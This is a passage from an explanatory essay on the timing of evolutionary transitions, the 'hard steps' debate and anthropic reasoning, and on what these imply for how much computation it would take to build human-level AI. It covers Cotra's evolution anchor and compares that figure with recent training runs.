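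A simple model with one evolutionary step, which occurs at a constant rate λ, shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose intelligence must evolve within 5 billion years of the start of life, and does so after 4.1 billion. Among planets where it evolves in time, the likelihood of that date is λe^(−λt)/(1 − e^(−λT)), with t = 4.1 and T = 5.

| Rate at which intelligence arises | Planets that succeed in time | Likelihood of arrival at 4.1 |
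|---|---|---|
| Approaching zero | Almost none | 0.20 |
| Once per 5 billion years | 63% | 0.14 |
| Once per billion years | 99% | 0.017 |

The late date is strong evidence against a rate of one per billion years. But a rate at which most planets succeed fits nearly as well as one at which almost none do, and the likelihood is about 0.20 whether one planet in a thousand succeeds or one in 10^1000. Averaged over the Jeffreys prior, this sketch gives 1.46 for Kipping's ratio, close to his own results. In the same sketch, the data favour rare success (f below one half) over common success (f above one half) by about two to one.

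Biologists recently dated the last universal common ancestor, from which all known organisms descend, to 4.2 billion years ago. Kipping (2025) uses that date in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* and gets odds of at least 13 to 1 that life arises quickly under Earth's conditions, up from about 9 to 1 with the zircons. Brewer and colleagues are more cautious and conclude that life could still be rare despite its early start on Earth. Either way, Kipping's result is evidence about how often life begins (f_l), not about whether intelligence follows.

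### Evidence from several transitions

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, reach a far more pessimistic conclusion by including more dates. One version of their model has three transitions: life 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, and intelligence now. Before using the dates, they give 27 percent of their belief to rates at which a planet like Earth would have better than a 1 percent chance of completing all three. Afterwards this falls to 0.2 percent. About 94 percent of their belief then goes to chances below one in 10^12, and 70 percent to chances below one in 10^24. (These figures include the origin of life, so they correspond to f_l multiplied by f_i.)

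Most of this pessimism comes from the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues let each transition's typical time lie anywhere from 10^-14 to 10^10 billion years, with equal weight on each of the 24 factors of ten. The dates rule out the thirteen or so below 100 million years. That leaves about two near Earth's lifetime and nine beyond it, and the dates barely help to choose among those nine. The authors acknowledge that only the prior determines how much weight to give extremely long times.

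They defend the wide range by arguing that some transitions may have needed a precise combination of rare events. A protein of 300 units, for example, has more than 10^285 possible shapes, far too many for a random search. To consider it even 10 percent likely that the chance of success is better than 10 percent, they would have to assume that none of the three transitions typically takes longer than 40 billion years. They call that limit unrealistic, but it is only about eight times the habitable window, and nobody has measured how long any of these transitions typically takes. Someone who thinks evolution usually proceeds by small, useful improvements could reasonably adopt such a limit.

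The result also depends on SSA-style reasoning. Under SIA, the same model rules out extremely slow rates and favours those that reliably produce intelligence. Evidence that any transition happened twice independently would also show that it is not astronomically rare. Evidence that a transition happened earlier than thought usually would not show this. For example, even if complex cells had existed three billion years ago, they could still typically take more than a trillion years to evolve.

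Red dwarfs are small stars that last about a trillion years. If their planets were as habitable as Earth, they should produce vastly more observers than planets like ours, because the chance of success grows as t^n. But we orbit a yellow star. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that red dwarf planets are less habitable than Earth by a factor of more than 10,000. Climate models could help to test this.

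### Was evolution waiting for oxygen?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They reject Carter's assumption that nothing delayed our arrival, and suggest instead that each major transition could not happen until the environment allowed it, and then happened fairly readily.

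Oxygen is their main example. The atmosphere had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and the level settled near today's only 420 to 400 million years ago. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88 percent. Earth has therefore been reliably suitable for humans for only the last 9 percent of its history. Complex cells and animals also need oxygen, but much less, and geologists disagree about whether a shortage held animals back.

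If human-level intelligence became possible 400 million years ago and will remain possible for another 900 million, we arrived less than a third of the way through the window. In the one-step sketch, the likelihood is now 0.77 in the slow limit and 0.97 at a rate of one per 500 million years, at which intelligence evolves on 93 percent of planets. The timing now favors the faster rate instead of the slow limit, but the evidence is as weak as before.

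Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried something similar, treating their last two transitions as impossible until oxygen was high and vertebrates had reached land. This increased support for fast rates, but they still assigned over 60 percent probability to chances below one in 10^12. So even if oxygen explains the delay, the transitions that followed may still have been hard.

Supporters of hard steps also point out that several transitions seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues consider five: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They offer three explanations other than improbability:

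- **Lost lineages.** Other cases may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Biologists long believed that complex cells had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent light-harvesting organ only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had independently done much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known. Had they lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would have known.
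- **Preemption.** The first lineage may have shut out later ones, as humans may have done.
- **Pulling up the ladder.** A successful lineage may destroy the conditions that produced it. Life probably began without oxygen, then filled the air with it.

These possibilities make a transition's uniqueness poor evidence that it was improbable. They do not show that any of the five was probable, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They also concede that oxygenation may itself be unlikely on other planets, in which case the hard steps would be geological. But they argue that once photosynthesis had begun to release oxygen, the gas may have been bound to build up in the air eventually.

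### Hanson's reply and possible tests

Hanson answered on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Life Without Hard Steps?* He grants that each known transition might have waited for the right environment, but thinks this leaves their timing unexplained. The major transitions are roughly evenly spaced, and the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable is about as long as the gaps between them. Hard steps would produce that pattern, but if the environment caused the delays, the pattern looks like a coincidence.

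The even spacing is weaker evidence for hard steps than it seems. Hard steps have equal gaps on average, but individual gaps vary widely. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, there is only about a 10 percent chance that every gap between them is at least 500 million years, as in the sequence that Mills and colleagues examine. Researchers also chose which events to count, and may have preferred widely spaced ones. The time remaining is better evidence. Oxygen levels depend on life and geology, while the end of the habitable window depends on the Sun, so Mills and colleagues still have to explain why the two timescales are so similar or accept that it is a coincidence.

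Hanson also objects that we see no civilisations spreading through space. If no step on the way to humans was hard, something else must explain why. It could be a condition that a planet gets only one chance to meet, or a barrier still ahead of us.

Telescopes may eventually help settle the dispute. If Mills and colleagues are right, Earth-like planets with life should commonly develop oxygen-rich atmospheres as they age, and signs of technology should be common on those that are old enough. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is a hard step, astronomers should find many planets with life but no oxygen, and very few with both. Mills and colleagues also want biologists to look for evidence that the transitions had second origins that were later lost, and to establish what conditions each transition required. Geologists could then check when Earth first met those conditions.

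### The genetic code and language

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that the real bottlenecks are the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language, rather than the events named in most lists of hard steps. This is close to Carter's original suggestion of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development.

Prokopenko and colleagues argue that both transitions involve a code that is useless without something to interpret it. Genes specify proteins, but cells can read genes only with molecular machinery that the genes themselves specify. They write this as a pair of conditions, I = f(C) and C = g(I), where C is the code, I is the interpreter, f stands for building the interpreter from the code, and g stands for the processes by which the organism preserves and copies the code. Evolution has to produce a pair that satisfies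 both conditions at once and remains stable despite errors. They suggest that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads to such a pair and that small disturbances push a population off those paths.

The early date of life is evidence against the first bottleneck, the genetic code, at least if it behaves like a hard step. The last universal common ancestor already had the code only about 200 million years after the first evidence of oceans. If the code and language were the only two hard steps in a window of 5.3 billion years, the first would come that early only 7 percent of the time. The code may also be part of the origin of life, and so belong to f_l. Language clearly belongs to f_i and is the better candidate. It arose late, only humans are known to have it in open-ended form, and it separates us from the clever animals that evolved repeatedly.

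## What the evolution of intelligence says about the difficulty of AI

If human-level intelligence took extraordinary luck to evolve, engineers may need similar luck to build it. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec drew a more hopeful lesson from evolution. He pointed out that octopuses and crows had become intelligent separately from mammals, and he compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had mastered long before engineers did. If something has evolved, he argued, designing an equally good version cannot be impossibly difficult. He thought the main obstacle was computing power. He estimated that the computers of the day were up to a million times too slow to match human vision, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years.

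Others doubted that slow computers were what held AI back. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) argues that existing ideas might not be enough even on machines a billion times faster, and that existing machines might be enough with better programs.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the evolutionary argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. The second is that if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom think the second premise rests on several unstated assumptions, and they distinguish two ways of defending it.

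| Step | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evolution produced human intelligence. | The same |
| 2 | If so, human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce. | The same |
| 3 | If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the natural selection that led to us. |
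| 4 | If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long. | |
| Conclusion | Engineers will build human-level AI before long. | Engineers will be able to evolve human-level AI on computers before long. |

Step 3 of the argument from problem difficulty depends on confidence in engineers, which has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough of this confidence would not need the evolutionary argument, since very clever engineers might solve even problems that are too hard for evolution. Flight is the usual example. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an imaginary sceptic objects that evolution took billions of generations to produce birds, so engineers might have to breed flying machines and let most of them crash. Engineers built planes without doing this, but flight is a single example,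 and people cite it because it worked.

Both arguments also need step 2, which depends on f_i. If human-level intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets with life, its evolution here does not show that it was easy. But a low f_i suggests that AI is hard only if the unlikely part of evolution is something engineers must repeat. They don't have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell, for example, because computers run on electricity. Suppose nervous systems evolve on one in a billion planets with life, and half of those planets go on to produce human-level intelligence. Then f_i is tiny, but an engineer who starts with artificial neurons is already past the unlikely part.

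### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of brains in one year. They start by counting neurons. If each of the world's roughly 10^19 insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, insects would have 10^24 neurons in total. They multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons among them.

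The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. Models that treat groups of neurons as units might need as little as one operation per neuron per second, while the most detailed models need about 10^10. Fitting a billion years into one also means running everything a billion times faster than life:

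10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (1 to 10^10) = 10^34 to 10^44 operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give 10^31 operations per second as the lower end of their range, but their own inputs give 10^34. This looks like a slip, and it matters a little because they conclude that a century of growth in computing power would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer could perform 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century of growth at that rate would just reach 10^31. With 10^34 as the lower end, their conclusion holds across the whole range.

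Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a forecast of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at a typical moment, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing 10^4 operations per second. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10^41 operations, which she called the "evolution anchor".

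Cotra's figure is a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom give a range of speeds. Over a year, which has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, their range corresponds to totals from 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51. The lower end is close to Cotra's figure. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked her figure in a different way. They supposed that all the energy the Earth receives from the Sun went into computation, as efficiently as in a human brain or body. This gave upper limits of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40.

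Natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence, and engineers could probably do better. Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, so selection often favours smaller ones. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Much of natural selection also has nothing to do with intelligence, as when immune systems and parasites evolve in response to each other, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. A programmer could select for intelligence directly, using a series of gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom say that this kind of improvement could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". Since the evolutionary argument might need a reduction of as many as 30, they doubt that it succeeds.

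Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a simulation of evolution has to include the animals' surroundings, because neurons respond to them. He uses the video game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10^11 operations per second, as an example of a world that takes little computation to simulate. One copy would add almost nothing to the total, but if each of Cotra's 10^21 animals needed its own copy, the worlds would take fifty million times as much computation as the brains. A commenter on Sempere's post replies that very long training in simple games might be enough. Shulman and Bostrom also expect an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. This is plausible, but nobody knows how simple such a world could be.

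### How rare success multiplies the cost

All these estimates are for one run of evolution on one planet. If only one run in a million produces human-level intelligence, engineers would need to simulate a million runs on average to get one success, and three million for a 95 percent chance of at least one. A million runs would raise Cotra's estimate from 10^41 operations to 10^47. The LessWrong post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* presents this as a threat to the whole estimate, because the observation selection effect keeps us from knowing how many runs to multiply by. If the chance were one in 10^1000, no computer could ever simulate enough runs to expect a success.

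One commenter there objects that a single, longer run would use computing power better than many separate ones. The hard-steps model supports this in some cases. Suppose that two equally hard steps follow the first nervous systems, and that one planet in a million completes both in time. A simulation isn't limited by the Sun's lifetime. If it ran a thousand times as long, it would succeed about 41 percent of the time, so the computing needed would be thousands of times that of one run of the original length, instead of a million times. With only one hard step, a longer run would not reduce the computing needed.

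Longer runs would also not help if evolution gets stuck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that most planets quickly evolve a type of nervous system that can never support human-level intelligence, and that animals with it occupy every niche where a better type might have appeared. Engineers would then have to start again after each failure. They could not detect this problem from the fossil record, because on the few planets with a better type, evolution would proceed at the usual pace.

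### Whether intelligence was hard to evolve

Under SIA, which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, step 2 is almost certainly true. But the sky appears empty, so if intelligence evolves easily, something must stop civilisations from spreading through space. SIA favours explanations in which the obstacle comes after intelligence evolves, because they allow more observers like us. For example, civilisations might destroy themselves or find travel between stars impossible. Even someone who initially gave such explanations a probability of 0.1 percent would end up strongly preferring them.

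That preserves the premise but also counts against powerful AI. Katja Grace, whose 2010 thesis Shulman and Bostrom discuss in a footnote, argued that advanced AI should be better than humans at overcoming the barriers to interstellar travel. The absence of visible alien civilizations would then be evidence that nobody builds AI that powerful.

Shulman and Bostrom think Bostrom's simulation argument may make this point moot. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, advanced civilisations could create far more observers with our experiences than ever lived on real planets. Under SIA, even a small initial probability that we live in a simulation would then become a near certainty. Our seeing no aliens might then be only weak evidence about the real galaxy, and the existence of such simulations would suggest that advanced AI is feasible.

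So SIA supports the evolutionary argument, but people who accept it must also become certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them, if they initially gave that idea any positive probability. Anyone who finds these conclusions unbelievable has a reason to doubt SIA and should not rely on it in forecasts about AI.

Under SSA, which treats us as a random sample of observers, Shulman and Bostrom find "perhaps moderate support" for step 2. The repeated evolution of clever animals is evidence against it being very hard to get from early nervous systems to crows or octopuses. Hard steps should be scattered over billions of years, and two would rarely fall within the same six million, so probably at most one has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about that long ago.

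The LessWrong post goes further and suggests that the change from ape to human was too quick to include any hard step. Whether it was too quick depends on when the step first became possible. If only an ape could take it, and about a billion habitable years remained, a hard step would happen within the first six million years only 0.6 percent of the time. If any clever animal could take it, it may have been possible for 100 million years, and the chance of it happening within that time rises to 9 percent. Timing is therefore fairly good evidence against a hard step that only apes could take, but much weaker evidence against one that crows and elephants could also have taken, which may be true of symbolic language.

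Shulman and Bostrom caution that further improvements to the design of octopus or crow brains might never lead to human-level intelligence. They compare this with chess programs, which beat every human at chess but are of little use for anything else. If crow brains are limited in the same way, their repeated evolution shows only that brains with this limitation evolve easily.

If early neurons evolved through rare luck, that matters for building AI only if artificial neurons lack whatever made the real ones special. Computer models already predicted the behaviour of individual neurons well in 2012, but Shulman and Bostrom thought the models might still miss something subtle. If intelligence evolved because of lucky geology or a lack of asteroid impacts, that would be less of a worry, since engineers need neither.

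### What AI has shown so far

As of December 2026, there is more direct evidence of what engineers can build. In November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He found the proof with Claude, an AI system made by his employer, Anthropic. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. No crow or octopus can come close to doing original mathematics at that level, and almost no humans can do it.

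AI still has some surprising weaknesses. Also in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of the 18 models they tested got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Moravec had noticed in 1976 that computers did worst at the things people do most naturally, and he listed seeing first.

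These abilities took far less computation than evolution used. The largest training run listed by the research group Epoch AI, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

| Process | Total operations |
|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32, by Cotra's estimate | 10^24 |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| The evolution of brains, by Cotra's estimate | 10^41 |
| The same evolution repeated until it succeeds, if one run in a million does | 10^47 |

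Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much computation as a human brain does while growing up, but evolution used 200 trillion times as much as Grok 4. Newer models may have used more, but even a model trained with a hundred times as much computation as Grok 4 would fall short of evolution by a factor of two trillion. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, estimates that algorithms have also become about three times as efficient each year, while she had expected a gain of about 30 percent. Five years of tripling would make Grok 4's training equivalent to about 10^29 operations with the algorithms of 2020, which is still roughly a trillionth of the evolution anchor.

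A commenter on the LessWrong post concludes that the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, refutes the evolution anchor. Another replies that 10^41 was only an upper limit. The second commenter is closer to how Cotra used the number, since she gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 percent, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* records, and kept another 10 percent for the possibility that all her anchors were too low. Progress since then makes it much less plausible that engineers must use as much computation as evolution did, but it does not show that evolution could have produced intelligence with less.

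It is harder to judge whether AI is evidence about f_i. In one respect it is better evidence than our own history, because the selection effect does not guarantee it, and we would still exist if every attempt to build AI had failed. If workable designs for intelligence were as rare as Hard Intelligence implies, we should have expected engineers who started with nothing to fail.

But language models learn from text that humans wrote. Even GPT-3, a model from 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra equates to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. That text contains language, mathematics and the results of centuries of science, all produced by brains that had already evolved. The 5 × 10^26 operations do not include the computation it took to evolve those brains. In this respect AI resembles a descendant of ours more than a separate lineage, so it is poor evidence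 of how often intelligence evolves independently.

AI's success is evidence against one reason for thinking f_i is low, which is that almost no physical system could work as a general intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about whether animals elsewhere would evolve language, and no evidence about whether their planets would have complex cells or enough oxygen. The models started beyond the gap between clever animals and humans, and that gap is the part of the path where the biological evidence is weakest.

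A better test would start with simple artificial creatures and no human data. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that computer scientists study which environments are best for evolving intelligence and how much computation they require. If the creatures repeatedly developed language and cumulative culture, that would be good evidence that the last stage is not hard. The experimenters could also count the failed runs, which no one can do for planets where intelligence never evolved.
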